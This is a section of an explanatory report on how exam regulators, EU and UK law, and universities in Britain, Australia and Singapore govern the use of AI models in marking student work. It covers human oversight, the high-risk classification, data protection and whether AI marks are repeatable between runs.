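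The dilemma is much milder when checking a mark is quicker than marking from scratch. Some of the teachers interviewed for *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) accepted AI marking where they could give the model a standard, such as an answer key or criteria. A teacher with an answer key can check a quiz mark in seconds, but checking an essay mark against a criterion such as "uses evidence well" still requires reading the essay.

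## Rules of exam regulators and the law

Exam boards in England may not let an AI system mark students' work on its own. European Union law will allow AI to mark work that counts towards a result, but from December 2027 it will class such systems as high-risk and place duties on the companies that make them and the institutions that use them. Data protection law also limits important decisions made without human involvement. Several large tests already use computer scoring, mostly with systems quite unlike a chatbot.

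### England's rule against AI as sole marker

In September 2023, Ofqual told all the awarding organisations it regulates (exam boards and other bodies that award qualifications) that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. Ofqual (2024) explained that its rules require human judgement in marking decisions. It also took the precautionary view that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency about how a system awards marks could make results unfair.

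Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* (2023), a notice from one awarding organisation, quotes Ofqual's definition of an assessor as a "person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". Ofqual would therefore have to change its rules requiring human judgement before an AI could mark alone, even if better models removed the worries about bias and inaccuracy.

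Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) also gives a reason that has little to do with accuracy. It argues that students spend years preparing for exams in the legitimate expectation that trained people will mark them, and that qualifications are valuable only while the public trusts them. Expectations can change, so this is a weaker reason for a permanent ban, but a regulator can't ignore it.

The rule covers a lot of marking. Ofqual oversees 248 awarding organisations, which issued 11.8 million certificates in the 2024 to 2025 academic year, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026). The certificates include those for GCSEs, A levels, vocational qualifications and apprenticeship assessments, but not university degrees.

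Teachers mark some of the work for these qualifications. Ofqual (2026) explains in its guide for schools and colleges that it regulates the awarding organisations, so its rules apply to teachers through those organisations. Gateway Qualifications applies the ban to all work that a school or college marks for its qualifications, whoever set the task, and to the internal checks on that marking. A teacher who pasted coursework into a chatbot and entered its marks without checking them would break the rule. Ofqual's rules would not stop the same teacher from using the chatbot on ordinary homework.

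Not all computer marking counts as AI under this policy. Ofqual follows a government definition in which AI is "adaptive" and "autonomous", meaning it can go beyond its original purpose and make decisions without a person. A program that only applies marking rules set by experts is neither, so software can still mark multiple-choice questions or check answers for a word such as "oxygen". Older essay-marking engines are harder to classify because their formulas stay fixed after training, but no expert wrote each scoring rule.

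### How much human marking is enough

Ofqual supports the use of AI to check human marking and train new markers. For example, an AI could mark the same scripts as an examiner. If the two marks for a script differed widely, a second examiner could review it or the first could receive more training. Variation between runs does less harm here because the AI's mark never becomes the student's result, though an odd mark may still waste an examiner's time or leave a mistake unnoticed.

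The ban is hard to apply when an AI marks first and a person checks. Williamson describes the banned practice in one passage as using AI as the sole means of setting a mark, and in another as using it as the "sole or primary marker". If an AI marks 200 scripts and an examiner checks 20, the AI is clearly the primary marker, but whether it is the sole marker depends on how much the checks count. Williamson says a key regulatory question is what type and degree of human involvement accountability requires, which suggests that Ofqual has not settled it.

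She also cites a legal argument by Tjong Tjin Tai that an AI is the real decision-maker whenever a person approves its decisions without real scrutiny. By that test, if an examiner approves every mark after a quick look, the AI has done the marking. This is a realistic worry, since the Greek teachers studied by Goulas and colleagues left many wrong marks uncorrected even with a checklist.

Ofqual published an updated version of its policy on 16 July 2026. It said its general approach "remains the same", according to *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children. The summary of the new version is more positive about AI than the old one. It mentions efficiency, productivity and economic growth, and it responds to a request from the business secretary as well as the education and science secretaries.

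Ofqual's chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, was less welcoming in a speech that month. Dyson (2026), in *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*, reports that he said AI could cut costs and increase accuracy in the qualifications system, and was already doing so. But he thought it was "not actually as good as you might think" at marking, because it makes mistakes and reflects biases. He also wanted legislation to make clear what AI may and may not do.

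### The case for moving faster

The e-Assessment Association, a professional body whose community includes awarding organisations and technology companies, wants regulators and exam boards to move from discussing AI to using it. In *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, it points out that exam boards rely on double marking, moderation and statistical checks because human markers get tired and their standards drift. It therefore argues that AI should be judged on whether it makes this system more accurate and fairer, not on whether it is perfect.

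That is a reasonable test, but the association's main evidence does not show that AI passes it. In one project, AI marks agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time across tens of thousands of responses. The association does not describe the questions or say how many marks were available. These details matter because if 90% of students get a one-mark question right, a system that gives everyone the mark will agree with a perfect marker 90% of the time. Even at 91% agreement, a paper with 20 one-mark questions would have nearly two disagreements per student.

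The project sent responses to people when the system's confidence was low, and kept records so that staff could examine every decision. It is therefore evidence for combining AI with human markers, not for letting AI mark alone. The association calls human oversight fundamental, so its position is closer to Ofqual's than its call for speed suggests. The two differ more over how much evidence a board should need before it starts.

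Ofqual's rule need not prevent boards from collecting that evidence. A board can have an AI mark scripts alongside its examiners without counting the AI's marks towards the results. It can also have the AI mark the same scripts several times, at little extra cost. But because boards rarely reuse questions, evidence that an AI marks one summer's history paper well may not hold for the next. Williamson concludes that each qualification needs its own evidence, and that AI marking may be more viable where similar students do similar tasks repeatedly.

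RM, a company adding AI marking to its exam software, says in its blog post *The implications of Ofqual's AI policy update for digital assessment* that some countries want to adopt AI marking faster than Ofqual's requirements appear to allow. English exam boards that operate abroad may therefore face different rules for similar exams.

### What counts as high-risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates AI partly by its use. Annex III lists systems intended to "evaluate learning outcomes" as high-risk, including when those outcomes steer a student's learning. Read literally, this could cover practice feedback as well as exams, because the purpose of formative assessment is to steer learning.

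The European Commission takes a narrower view in its proposed interpretation. European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, are meant to help companies, institutions and national authorities to classify systems in the same way. European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a page on its AI Act help desk, lists examples for education:

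| System | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Marks tests, quizzes or exams that count towards a final evaluation | High-risk | It proposes grades and so affects summative evaluation |
| Learning assistant that reports grades, strengths and weaknesses after each unit | High-risk | Teachers also use the reports when they decide final grades |
| Language app that students choose to use and that leads to no credential | Not high-risk | No institution requires it |
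| Pronunciation tool for students | Not high-risk | Teachers do not use its feedback for grades |
| Calculator that averages existing grades | Exempt | It performs a narrow procedural task |
| Tool that checks a teacher's exam questions for errors | Exempt | It improves work a person has already done |
| Tool that flags unusual patterns in teachers' grading | Exempt | It detects patterns, and a person investigates them |

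The Commission accepts that the learning assistant supports formative evaluation by giving students ongoing feedback. But the teacher also uses its output "to inform decisions about student's grades at the end of the academic period", which affects summative evaluation. It is enough that the teacher is meant to take the output into account, even if it neither sets the final grade nor counts towards it by a formula.

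In the history tutor's case, a tool that comments on the 1848 draft is probably not high-risk if nobody uses its output for a grade. If it is designed to produce a report that the tutor will consult in June when deciding whether a borderline student deserves a First, it probably is high-risk, even if it is called "formative".

The examples do not cover a case that falls between these. A university might require every student to submit practice essays to a tool that marks them, and tutors might use the marks only to plan their teaching. No grade depends on the tool, so the Commission's reasoning about the learning assistant does not apply. But the tool evaluates learning outcomes and steers learning, which is what Annex III describes. The Commission puts a learning companion for neurodivergent students outside the high-risk category even though it informs teaching. One reason is that the companion,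 unlike the university's tool, is not intended to assess learning.

### Exceptions for minor tasks

A system on the Annex III list can avoid being classed as high-risk if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a human has already completed, detects patterns in earlier decisions or does preparatory work. These exceptions never apply to systems that profile people, which roughly means automatically using personal data to assess their abilities, behaviour or circumstances.

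The Commission's examples of preparatory work in education come from other uses, such as translating and indexing the documents in university applications. Software that transcribes handwritten exam scripts might also qualify if it only prepares them for marking. But a language model can change the mark if it "corrects" a student's mistake while transcribing it. A provider would need to show that this does not happen before it could safely rely on the exception.

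The exemption for tools that flag unusual grading covers a use close to the quality assurance that Ofqual encourages. In the Commission's example, a teacher who has usually given high grades for an assignment suddenly gives low ones to students who completed it in the same way. The software flags the change, which can lead to different grades, but only after a person has reviewed whether the change was justified.

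In *Not all AI in assessment is high risk*, the e-Assessment Association asks the Commission to distinguish more clearly between systems that determine results, systems that make recommendations to people, and systems that support assessment without evaluating individual students, with separate examples of each. The existing exceptions cover much of the last group. The main disagreement is about recommendations, because the Commission treats a system that proposes grades as high-risk even if a teacher makes the final decision.

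The evidence on human review supports the Commission's position. The Greek teachers only partly corrected wrong marks, so a recommended mark can do much of the harm of a final one. A teacher's ability to reject a recommended mark is therefore a poor reason to treat it as low-risk.

The classifications may still change. Consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the Commission has until August 2027 to publish the final guidelines. If it takes that long, schools and universities will have about four months to act on them before the duties begin.

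### What high-risk status will require

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for education and the other uses in Annex III, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. One reason was a delay in the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow.

Three of the requirements bear directly on marks:

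- **Accuracy.** A high-risk system must be appropriately accurate and robust, and perform consistently in those respects throughout its life. The provider must state its accuracy, and how it measured it, in the instructions. The Act sets no minimum figure for marking.
- **Logging.** The system must automatically record events while it runs. Both the provider and the institution must keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
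- **Human oversight.** People must be able to understand the system's limits, notice faults and ignore or reverse its output. The institution must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The accuracy requirement would make it harder for a company to sell an essay marker without publishing any test results. But "appropriate" is open to interpretation. A provider could truthfully report that its marks are within 5 marks of a human marker's on average, without revealing 12-mark errors like those Corsi and colleagues found on First-class essays.

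Six months is also a short time to keep marking records. If a student receives a mark in June and appeals the following January, the log could be gone. The log may also leave out the prompt and the model's reply, so an institution that wants to defend its marks should keep more records than the Act requires, and for longer.

The oversight rule requires providers to design systems so that reviewers can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. However, the Greek teachers' distrust of AI did not make them more careful. The Act also does not require anyone to read every essay, so a university could formally comply even if its reviewers catch few errors.

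Who has these duties depends on how an institution uses AI. If it buys a marking product, the seller is the provider and has most of the technical duties. If a university sets up a general chatbot to mark final essays, the university may become the provider, because it has given the system a new, high-risk purpose. It would then have to test and document the system as a software company would. For a small department with thirty essays, that would probably cost far more than marking them by hand.

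Organisations that use AI must already take steps to support their staff's understanding of it. The original wording required a "sufficient" level of understanding, but the AI Omnibus softened this and made clear that nobody has to guarantee a particular level. A school that gives teachers an AI marking tool could reasonably be expected to explain that the marks may change between runs.

Unlike Ofqual's rule, the AI Act does not ban AI as a sole marker. But its scope is wider, because it covers universities and ordinary school grades as well as public exams, and it applies even when a teacher decides the final mark.

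### Grades and automated decisions

Data protection law matters mainly when no person has a real part in deciding a grade. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. In contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

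A mark on a practice essay is very unlikely to have a significant effect, but one that decides whether a student graduates almost certainly does. EU data protection authorities have named access to education as an example of a significant effect. Marks on single assignments fall in between, depending on how much the assignment counts. A 58 may change nothing on an assignment worth 5% of one course, but may decide the degree class on a dissertation.

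Adding a person to the process does not necessarily avoid Article 22. The same authorities require the person to have the power and competence to change the decision, and their involvement to be more than a token gesture. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a loan.

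An AI mark could be similar to the credit score in the SCHUFA case if tutors nearly always adopt it. The tutor would formally decide the grade, but in practice the decision would come from the model. The case was about loans, so it is uncertain how far a court would apply it to marks. To avoid the problem, a university could record how often its tutors change AI marks. Very few changes would be a warning sign unless the university also had good evidence that the marks were right.

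The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since relaxed its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows organisations to make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, provided they tell the person affected about the decision, let them respond, and allow them to contest it and have a human intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or ethnic origin.

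Essays can contain sensitive data. A nursing student might write about her own illness, or a theology student about his faith. It isn't clear whether marking such an essay counts as basing a decision on that data, but a university would have to consider the question before letting a model mark alone.

For most other work, UK data protection law now allows a machine to set a grade, provided that students can have a person review it. As with regrades, this right helps only the students who use it. Ofqual's ban is much stricter, but it does not cover degrees, so British universities have to rely largely on their own rules.

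### Tests that computers already score

Computers have scored high-stakes tests for years, as supporters of AI marking often point out, but most of these systems were trained on answers that people had already marked. The organisations that run them also usually keep some human checks.

Texas introduced automated scoring of written answers across its state school tests in 2024. According to the *Texas Tribune*, the state education agency trained the system on about 3,000 human-scored answers and planned to have people rescore about a quarter of the answers, including those the system scored with low confidence and unusual ones, such as those containing slang or another language. The agency expected to save $15 million to $20 million a year. It distinguished the system from AI on the grounds that the system does not keep learning from the answers it scores. Ofqual makes a similar distinction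 between adaptive and fixed software.

Tests for university applicants combine human and computer marking in different ways. In the Graduate Record Examination, the testing company ETS has used an essay-scoring engine alongside a human marker. If the two scores are close, ETS averages them. If not, a second person marks the essay and ETS discards the computer's score. Pearson's PTE Academic, an English-language test, relies more on automated scoring, although Pearson added human checks for some spoken and written answers in 2025. The Duolingo English Test also uses automated scoring, and its human reviewers mainly look for cheating.

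Marks hardly vary between runs with ETS's essay engine and the Texas system, because neither is a generative model that writes out a mark in reply to a prompt. Their record is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a university gave a chatbot 200 history essays and a rubric.

In 2025, Massachusetts found that an AI system run by the testing contractor Cognia had given incorrect scores to about 1,400 essays in the state's school tests, according to NBC10 Boston. A teacher in Lowell read some of her third-grade pupils' work over the summer and noticed that the scores did not fit the essays. The state's education department said Cognia had rescored the essays and districts had received corrected results in August.

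People reread about 10% of the essays that the AI scored. A random tenth would be expected to include about 140 of the 1,400 affected essays, yet a teacher in Lowell, not a second reader, raised the alarm. The second readings may not have covered the stage where the fault arose, or the readers' disagreements with the AI may not have stood out. The state protected students by releasing preliminary results to schools, along with the essays, before the scores became final. A university could similarly let tutors see AI marks beside the work before it releases the marks.

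### Whether any rule requires repeatable marks

None of these laws or regulations expressly requires anyone to mark the same script twice and report the difference. Ofqual's condition on applying criteria consistently covers such a check only by implication. The AI Act requires consistent accuracy over a system's life, but a model could be right 80% of the time every month while its marks for individual essays changed from run to run.

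Professional standards are more detailed, though mostly voluntary. The International Test Commission and the Association of Test Publishers have issued joint guidelines for technology-based assessment. According to Williamson's summary, they list five arrangements, from fully automated marking with no human review to fully human marking. Ofqual forbids the first of these. The list covers how to divide marking between people and machines but does not specify how consistent the marks must be.

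In 2012, researchers at ETS published a widely used framework that comes closer to a practical test. It compares automated marks with human marks and with other measures of the same ability, and repeats many of these comparisons for different groups of students. Under its numerical thresholds, the quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) between automated and human marks should be at least 0.70 and no more than 0.10 below the agreement between two human markers.

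The models that Corsi and colleagues tested on psychology essays would not have met the first threshold at any of the three universities. The study can't show whether they would have met the second, because each essay had only one human mark. The second threshold would be easier to meet if two human markers agreed only moderately with each other.

The summary of this framework in Williamson's paper includes no check on whether an unchanged answer gets an unchanged mark. The omission was sensible in 2012, when the usual essay engines always gave the same answer the same mark, but it is serious for prompted language models, whose marks can vary between runs. The American professional standards for testing ask for evidence that scorers agree where scoring involves judgement, and one could treat each run as a separate scorer. But a provider that marked every script only once could produce a full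 set of figures on agreement with human marks without discovering how much its own marks vary.

Regulators could close this gap cheaply by requiring a provider to mark a few hundred scripts at least five times, on different days and with the settings it will actually use. The provider would also have to publish the typical difference in marks and the share of students whose grade changed. Regulators would still need to keep the comparison with human marks, because a model can give the same wrong mark every time.

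## Rules in universities and schools

Ofqual's ban on AI as the sole marker doesn't cover degrees, so British universities set their own rules on how tutors may use AI models. Universities in Australia and Singapore also set their own. Most of the published rules make a member of staff responsible for the final mark. They differ in how much of the marking a model may do first, and few address marks that vary between runs.

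### Comments and marks

The University of Sydney makes the clearest distinction between practice work and graded work. According to its *Should we use generative artificial intelligence tools for marking and feedback?*, staff must not use AI at any stage to determine marks that count towards a final grade. A human marker must also decide the initial comments on graded work. An approved tool may then correct the grammar, refine the wording or suggest further comments. On practice work, an approved tool may produce both comments and marks if students know about it and human markers regularly review the output.

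At Sydney, the history tutor could therefore use a model to comment on the 1848 draft and give it a mark of 58. For the final essay, the tutor would have to decide the mark and comments first, and could then ask the model to suggest anything missing.

The University of Melbourne's *Using AI for student assessment and feedback* allows staff to use AI to support their evaluation of students' work, as long as they review the output and remain responsible for the judgement. They may not rely on a new generative AI tool alone to mark work. A tutor at Melbourne could apparently ask a model to suggest a mark for a final essay, which a tutor at Sydney may not do.

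Melbourne has stricter rules than Sydney for practice work. Its staff must review the output of any AI system they use for feedback, whereas Sydney asks only for regular review. A Sydney student could get AI comments on a draft at midnight, but a Melbourne student might have to wait for a tutor to read them first, losing much of the speed that makes AI feedback attractive. Biranchi Poudyal, who researches AI governance at Charles Darwin University in Australia, described both universities' rules as current in November 2026, in Internet Policy Review's *University AI updates need renewed academic approval*.

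British universities' rules on AI marking and feedback range from detailed restrictions to almost none. *LSE Principles and Guidance for AI-assisted Marking & Feedback* (Gordon and Walker, 2025) sets out the principles that the London School of Economics adopted for a pilot year in 2025/26. Under these principles, lecturers should normally read and assess the work themselves. AI may help with feedback but may not decide marks or replace a second marker. The pilot excluded dissertations.

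In one of LSE's examples, a lecturer with more than 100 essays to mark writes an anonymous summary of how far each essay met the criteria, and Copilot turns the summary into comments for the lecturer to edit. The lecturer never gives Copilot the essay. Two runs would still produce different comments, but the mark couldn't change because both would start from the lecturer's judgement.

The University of Exeter's *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence in Marking and Feedback*, published in May 2026, requires a subject expert to read all assessed work and approve whatever the AI produces. Markers on the same assignment must use AI tools consistently. The University of Birmingham's *Principles on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools to Support Grading* is more permissive. Since September 2024, Birmingham's staff may use AI to support grading, moderation and feedback if they get approval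 first. External examiners, who come from other universities, should see samples of work that counts towards the final degree and was marked with AI support.

| University | Comments on practice work | Marks on practice work | Comments on graded work | Marks on graded work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Sydney | AI may write them, with regular human review | AI may give them, with regular human review | A person decides the first version | No AI at any stage |
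| University of Melbourne | AI may help, and staff review the output | AI may help but not decide alone | Same as practice work | Same as practice work |
| University of Birmingham | AI may help, with prior approval | AI may help, with prior approval | Same as practice work | Same, with samples to external examiners for degree work |
| LSE (Gordon and Walker) | AI may help to write up a person's feedback | A person decides | Same as practice work | Same as practice work |

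The 2024 version of the University of Leicester's *Policy on AI in Learning, Teaching and Assessment* accepts that AI may help to generate marks, provided that an expert reviews each student's mark. This is less strict than the policy's promise of assessment by "trained, human experts" suggests. Times Higher Education's *Resisting the temptations of AI may be impossible for underpaid markers* uses Leicester as an example of a university that presents AI-assisted marking as unethical.

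Many universities have not set detailed rules for how staff may use generative AI in assessment. Loughborough University's blog describes an analysis of 16 UK universities' public guidance for staff. All 16 documents connected generative AI with assessment, but only a minority gave concrete direction on uses such as marking, moderation or feedback.

Rules that require a person to read every essay, like Exeter's, limit how much time AI can save. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, imagines an instructor who reads 50 essays of 1,500 words and writes 200 words of comments on each, 85,000 words in all. Under such rules, AI can help only with the 10,000 words of comments, though that may still be worthwhile because writing is slower than reading.

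### What counts as AI grading

A university's permission for "AI grading" may cover only limited uses. The Star's *Lecturers at four Singapore universities use AI to grade students’ work* (2026) reports that Nanyang Technological University, the National University of Singapore and two others allow AI tools in grading work that counts towards students' grades. One tool, Gradescope, is used for maths and physics scripts. It groups similar handwritten answers so that the lecturer can give everyone in a group the same grade. A student may get too low a grade if the software groups a right answer with wrong ones, but the lecturer still chooses every grade. The University of Melbourne lets staff use Gradescope without special approval.

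*How do Imperial educators use AI for assessment?* (Daka, 2026), an article in Imperial College London's student newspaper, reports that the college encourages experiments and transparency but has no enforceable rules on when staff may use AI in marking or how they must tell students. In a compulsory software design course with about 230 students, Robert Chatley has experimented with a language model that checks weekly coding exercises against detailed rubrics. An ordinary algorithm then calculates the mark from the model's output. The exercises count for a small percentage of the module mark.

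Chatley told the newspaper that the results were often more consistent than human marking, and that where the two differed a lot, the human marker had usually missed something. He was comparing the tool with human feedback from earlier years, and the article gives no figures for repeated runs on the same code. Still, the detailed criteria and low stakes limit the damage from a changed mark. If the exercises were worth 5% of the module, a 10-mark difference between two runs would change the module mark by half a mark.

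Sydney's rule would forbid this course's AI marking, however little the exercises counted towards the final mark. The rule is easy to understand and apply, but it treats a weekly coding exercise the same as a dissertation. A limit on how much of a module AI may mark would fit the risk better, though departments would have to add up many small components to check it.

Like Sydney, Singapore Management University and the Singapore University of Social Sciences do not let AI grade work that counts towards a student's grade, and both cite accuracy and reliability as key concerns. Singapore Management University's *AI-Assisted Grading* lists personalised feedback and comments on low-stakes practice among the acceptable uses, with the instructor responsible for the result.

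Wits University in South Africa advises staff against marking assignments with generative AI because it can undermine interactions between students and teachers that are essential for learning. This objection would still apply if the models were better or more repeatable. It also weighs against the usual permission to use AI on drafts, because a conversation with the tutor can help the student most at the draft stage.

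### Consent and opt-outs

Before staff at the University of Sydney submit a student's work to AI for feedback or a practice mark, they must explain the use in writing and record the student's informed consent. Refusing must not affect the student's grades or the quality of their feedback. Equal feedback is hard to guarantee because a model may comment on a draft within a minute, while a tutor may not have time to give equally good comments to a student who declines.

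The University of Melbourne requires a statement of which AI tools staff will use, what they will use them for and how students can opt out. For students who opt out, staff rely solely on their own judgement. At LSE, staff must tell students when and how they use AI, and may not upload student work without explicit permission. Staff at the University of Exeter can use a template declaration with tick boxes for checking spelling, adjusting tone or matching comments to the criteria. Exeter recommends discussing AI use with students well before marking begins, and requires explicit consent for its pilot projects.

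When AI helps to set marks that count, a student's mark can depend on whether they opt out. Suppose a model gives about 66 to strong and weak essays alike, much as ChatGPT did in the bioscience study, and a tutor who sees that mark settles halfway between it and their own. A strong essay then gets 73 instead of 80, and a weak one gets 58 instead of 50. Opting out would therefore raise a strong student's mark and lower a weak student's. Exeter's requirement that markers use the same tools consistently would not prevent this, because one student could opt out while another with the same marker did not. Sydney avoids the problem by keeping AI out of graded marks.

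None of these four universities requires staff to tell students that another run might give a different mark. That is probably the most useful thing a student could know about a practice mark at Sydney. A mark reported as "58, usually within 3 marks if you run it again" would be a better guide than 58 alone.

Disclosing that feedback came from AI may make it less popular. Gordon and Walker cite research in which students who wrongly thought that AI feedback came from a person tended to rate it higher. They also cite a survey of more than 6,000 students, who valued AI feedback for being immediate and understandable but trusted human feedback more. Copeland points to studies in South Africa and South Korea that found distrust of AI grading, and sees a risk to universities' reputations. Opposition in surveys is hard to interpret, however, because the questions often don't specify the kind of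 marking or whether a person takes part.

### Teachers in schools

In England, the Department for Education has allowed teachers to use generative AI for "low-stakes marking, such as quizzes and homework", Times Higher Education reports. The Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the largest exam boards, accepts AI in marking essays for qualifications only if it is not the sole marker, in line with Ofqual's rule.

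Low-stakes work can also be used summatively. A teacher might average a year of AI-generated homework marks to predict a pupil's A level grade for a university application. No single piece of homework matters much, but a model that marks strong work down would lower the prediction.

The United States has no single rule for schools. Stateline's *As AI use in schools grows, lawmakers and districts scramble* (2026) reports that many pupils and teachers were already using AI in June, while state lawmakers and school districts were still catching up. A district's restriction on pupils' use of chatbots does not by itself determine whether teachers may mark with one.

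### Academic judgement

A student in England or Wales who has exhausted a university's own procedures can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), but the OIA cannot decide that an essay deserved a better mark. The Higher Education Act 2004, as quoted in the 2013 judgment *Mustafa v The Office of the Independent Adjudicator for Higher Education*, excludes a complaint "to the extent that it relates to matters of academic judgment".

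The OIA's *Guidance on the Rules* defines academic judgement as a judgement on a matter where an academic expert's opinion is essential. Judgements about marks, degree classes and the adequacy of feedback normally qualify. A decision does not qualify merely because an academic made it. The OIA can still consider whether the university followed fair procedures, what the facts were, how it treated the evidence, whether anyone was biased and whether an academic gave an opinion outside their competence.

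The OIA cannot help if the history student complains that the essay deserved 62 instead of 58, but it can investigate a complaint that nobody read the essay or that the tutor used a model when the university's rules forbade it.

Jim Dickinson, an associate editor at the higher education website Wonkhe, argues that AI marking could weaken universities' protection from complaints about marks (*AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card*, Wonkhe, 2026). He reasons that the protection depends on an expert having looked at the work and formed a view, and that students can't dispute the view but can dispute whether anyone formed one. He calls "who, or what, decided this mark?" a question of fact, which the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) can investigate.

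Dickinson argues that having an academic approve the model's mark may not be enough. He cites the experiment on Greek teachers and Ofqual's working paper as evidence of anchoring. He also argues that the university saves money only if the academic does not really rethink the mark, in which case the academic has not made the judgement. This argument is persuasive for essays but weaker for questions with an answer key, which an expert can check quickly.

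### The MBA student's complaint

The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) describes a case in which an MBA student complained that the feedback on a dissertation was too generic to be useful, and said that a detection tool had identified part of the feedback as AI-generated. The university said that it had not used AI and that its markers worked from a standard marking scheme and a template. It saw no change of tone between the flagged passages and the rest.

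The OIA rejected the complaint. It found that it was reasonable to give the marker's account of marking the dissertation more weight than the detection tool, since such tools can be unreliable. The student's criticism of the feedback was a challenge to academic judgement. Two people had marked the dissertation, and an external examiner had confirmed the quality of the assessment.

This defence would be weaker in a department that marks with AI. The marker could not say that no AI took part, and would have to explain what the model produced and what they did with it. If the records showed that the marker had approved 198 of 200 suggested marks within a minute each, this explanation might not be very convincing.

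The case also shows that a ban is hard to enforce. A student who suspects that a tutor secretly used a chatbot usually has only the style of the comments and an unreliable detection tool as evidence.

### Possible replies to Dickinson

LSE states that it will not accept challenges to academic judgement where staff have used AI-assisted feedback appropriately. This is reasonable in LSE's example, because the lecturer assesses the essay before Copilot writes anything. But a university can't extend a legal exclusion through its own policy, and whether the lecturer used AI appropriately is also a question of fact and procedure.

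A better reply is that the Act excludes a type of question, regardless of whether a person or a model answered it first. Deciding what mark an essay deserves still takes an expert, even if a model suggested the 58. The OIA would therefore be unlikely to replace the 58 with a mark of its own. If it found that no expert had formed a view, it could criticise the procedure and recommend that an expert mark the essay. The university could then no longer close the complaint so easily.

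That reply may become harder to make under the OIA's draft rules, which describe academic judgement as a decision that "can only be made by someone who has the appropriate academic expertise". A university that tells students its model marks as well as its lecturers do would have some trouble arguing that only a lecturer could have decided the mark. The OIA's *Scheme Consultation* (2026) has closed, and the OIA has announced that any new rules should take effect in autumn 2027. In *Students lose procedural rights in the OIA’s drive for simplicity*, Dickinson thinks the new definition is arguably clearer, but objects that the list of matters students can complain about has become thinner.

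Variation between runs could give students another argument. A student might show that the university's tool gives the same essay 58 on one run and 64 on the next. The OIA couldn't treat this as a reason to change the mark, which is a matter of academic judgement. But it can consider whether procedures are fair, and the student could argue that a procedure is unfair if the choice between two degree classes depends on chance. This argument would be weaker if a tutor had marked the essay before seeing either number.

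Records matter here because students can complain long after their work is marked. They currently have 12 months after the university's own procedures end to complain to the OIA, and the draft rules would reduce this to six months. Under either deadline, the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would often be too short.

So far, the danger to universities is mostly theoretical. The OIA's *Casework note* reports that the OIA receives few complaints about AI, almost all from students who have been through misconduct procedures over their own use of it. The OIA's *System under strain highlighted* adds that these complaints have not grown rapidly. However, few students can complain about AI marking if they do not know it happened.

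### When an update adds grading

A software update can make a university's approval of an AI tool out of date. In Internet Policy Review, Poudyal imagines a university that approves a tool only for helping lecturers write feedback. A later update lets the tool propose grades and upload them. The lecturer still clicks "Confirm", but the software has already supplied the score and the reasons for it.

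Poudyal argues that feedback and grades need separate academic approval even when one system produces both, because feedback helps students learn while grades often decide whether they progress. He would require a new review after three kinds of change:

- The tool moves from feedback to grading.
- Its role in decisions about misconduct changes.
- The person steps in later in the assessment than before.

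Academics responsible for assessment would decide whether the old approval still held. Technical and purchasing staff would supply most of the evidence about what had changed, and students could help identify harms.

Copeland notes that companies that sell learning platforms already advertise built-in AI grading. Under Melbourne's rules, staff need no approval for tools in the university's standard software suite. If one of those tools gained a button that suggested marks, a tutor could reasonably think that the existing permission covered it.

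Poudyal's proposal would catch a change in what a tool is used for, but not necessarily a change in the marks it gives. None of the three triggers would have applied to the ChatGPT-4o update that changed grades in the Chilean study, because the tool was used for grading both before and after. A full committee review after every model update would be excessive, but a department could re-mark some old scripts after each update and ask for a review only if the marks or their spread had changed.

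### Responsibility and repeatability

Most of these rules assign responsibility for a mark without setting how repeatable it must be. The University of Sydney makes human markers "100% responsible" for the accuracy, validity and quality of marks and feedback. This gives students someone to complain to and markers a reason to be careful. But at a university that lets AI suggest marks, a tutor can accept full responsibility for a 58 without knowing that another run of the AI would have given 64.

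Sydney's rule keeps run-to-run variation out of final grades because no AI mark can count towards them. The variation remains in practice marks, where it does less harm. LSE gets much the same result by having a person decide the mark. Neither university needs to measure how much a model's marks vary to protect final grades.

Rules that allow AI to suggest marks rely on human review, which addresses variation between runs only indirectly. Melbourne comes closest to controlling this variation by requiring staff to understand and manage prompts and inputs well. This can stop two tutors from using different instructions, but it does not affect randomness in the model's output or updates by the provider. Exeter requires an expert to confirm that marks are consistent, and Birmingham's external examiners see samples of work with the grading decisions, but neither the expert nor the examiners would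 notice the variation without seeing repeated runs.

*AI for marking*, a staff blog post from Queen Mary University of London, warns about both random variation and updates by the provider. Markers also need to know how much marks vary for the particular assignment.

Singapore Management University's *Artificial Intelligence in Teaching & Learning* describes a working group that is testing how well different grading tools work. The group's recommendations will inform changes to the policy. Since the university gives reliability as a reason for its ban, the tests should include marking the same scripts several times.
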